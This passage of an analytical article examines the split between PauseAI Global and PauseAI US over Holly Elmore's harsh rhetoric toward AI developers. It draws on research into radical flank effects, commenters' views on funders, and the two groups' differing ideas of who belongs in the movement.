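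Elmore has also raised the possibility of putting AI developers on trial. In *Holly's basilisk*, a Substack essay, she imagines a disaster that turns the public against the companies, and asks what would happen to those responsible. If they argued that building a superintelligence had not been a crime, she would remind them that Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg said much the same.

On LessWrong, some readers took this as a call for violence by the state, because Nuremberg ended in executions and the American constitution forbids punishing people under laws passed after the act. A defender answered that civilised societies hold trials instead of using violence. He thought existing laws, such as those against reckless endangerment, might be enough, and that a court should decide. Another participant objected on strategic grounds. Writers on conflict from Sun Tzu to Thomas Schelling advise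 leaving opponents a way out, since people with nothing to lose fight hardest.

Elmore could reply that the fear of prosecution might stop people from joining the companies. But it seems likely to keep those already there from leaving, because helping a movement that plans to prosecute you is unattractive. PauseAI Global wants these people to change sides, so the idea of trials is a bigger obstacle for it than an occasional insult.

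### Would a harsher group help a gentler one?

Shapira also defends Elmore with an argument about the Overton window, the range of opinions people consider acceptable in public. He finds that people rarely think certain thoughts until somebody else has voiced them, and that he feels freer to move in Elmore's direction when she goes further than he would. On its fundraising page, PauseAI US makes a similar argument about policy. It expects to do most of its good by shifting the window, which would make more moderate safety measures possible even without a treaty.

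This is the hopeful version of the radical flank effect. One commenter said that scholars of social movements roughly agree that it works, but the research is more mixed. In a study that supports it, *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), Herbert Haines found that moderate civil rights organisations received more money from outside supporters as radical Black groups became prominent in the 1960s, apparently because the supporters preferred to deal with the moderates.

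Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested the effect directly in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. In two online experiments, nearly 2,800 people read about factions of the animal rights or climate movement. The moderate faction was the same each time, but radical tactics by the other faction, such as destroying property, increased people's support for it, while a radical agenda did not.

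Radical tactics usually reduce support for the groups that use them. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found across six experiments that movements lost support when they used extreme protest tactics, such as blocking highways.

It is hard to say what this means for PauseAI. Elmore's agenda is nearly the same as Fournes's, and she uses harsh words, not blockades or sabotage, so any effect in either direction is probably smaller than in the experiments. Participants in the 2022 study also knew they were reading about two factions. People who think PauseAI and PauseAI US are the same organisation cannot compare them, and may just conclude that PauseAI is hostile. The opinion essay *You can't trust violence* describes this kind of damage in the environmental movement, where a few cases of arson and tree-spiking made the word "ecoterrorist" familiar to the public,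 although nearly all environmentalists are peaceful.

If Elmore's harshness can help PauseAI Global, it will do so only once people can tell the groups apart. The public break may help them do so, but the shared name makes that harder. One commenter suggested that a funder offer Elmore a deal in which she would give up the PauseAI name, start a group with a more combative name and be about 10% more careful in criticising people. Others thought PauseAI Global should change its own name.

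Neither organisation has tested whether moral condemnation works on its intended audience. One commenter doubted that it does, because their impression was that harsh condemnation had not achieved much for animal advocates. Elmore knows that field well, having worked on wild animal welfare. Social Change Lab found that anger moves people to act, which gives her some support, though the anger in its trial was about harms, not named researchers. Another commenter expected Elmore's posts to look level-headed to most Americans if AI caused mass unemployment or an industrial disaster.

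### What people said about the funders

PauseAI Global was short of money when it made the break, and several commenters suspected that the two were related. One claimed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large funder of AI safety work, had refused to support PauseAI because the fund had ruled out all advocacy and anything resembling a call for violence, which it defined very broadly. The same commenter thought this had made PauseAI Global too afraid of offending anyone. A second said that if big funders disliked PauseAI US and held the connection against PauseAI, cutting ties was hardly petty. A third predicted that PauseAI US would soon run out of donors.

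These are commenters' claims, and they do not fit together very well. If the fund refuses to fund any advocacy, PauseAI Global would gain nothing from it by dropping Elmore. At least one major funder also supported both sides. In April, Goldman described the Future of Life Institute as PauseAI's largest single funder. In May, a month after the attack on Altman's home, the institute published its recommended grant to PauseAI US.

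Lack of money may still have made PauseAI Global more cautious. Gates warns that underfunded campaign groups can develop a scarcity mindset and fail to act when they should. PauseAI's reputation also matters to people who give it no money. In a comment before the break, Fournes said that scientists such as Yoshua Bengio keep some distance from PauseAI to protect their middle-ground position. An organisation that wants their support has a reason to avoid public fights.

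### Two versions of the big tent

Both organisations admit people with almost any worry about AI, so they did not split over which worries belong in the movement. Nor did they split over technology. In the interview with Shapira, Elmore compared AI development to a speeding train with no brakes, but added that once people had stopped it, "Maybe we restart it and we go somewhere cool eventually." She opposes a set of companies and the people who help them. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she predicted that effective altruism would split into "pro-AI industry" and "anti-AI industry" camps.

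Elmore accepts almost any reason for wanting a pause, but she sees people who work at Anthropic, or who are too friendly with those who do, as being on the wrong side. PauseAI Global prefers to stay open to such people and asks its members to be civil to them. A machine learning engineer who is having doubts would probably find it easier to approach Fournes, who used to be one. A translator who has lost her clients to a chatbot may well want to say what she thinks of the people who built it. She might feel more at home with Elmore, because PauseAI Global's rules would let her criticise only what those people did.

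Admitting more kinds of people therefore makes a rule about conduct harder to keep. Many of the artists and workers whom PauseAI hopes to recruit have a personal grievance against particular companies, and being polite to those companies isn't why they would join. American volunteers have a more immediate problem, because Fournes wants to work with them but has disowned the leaders of the only national organisation in their country with PauseAI in its name.
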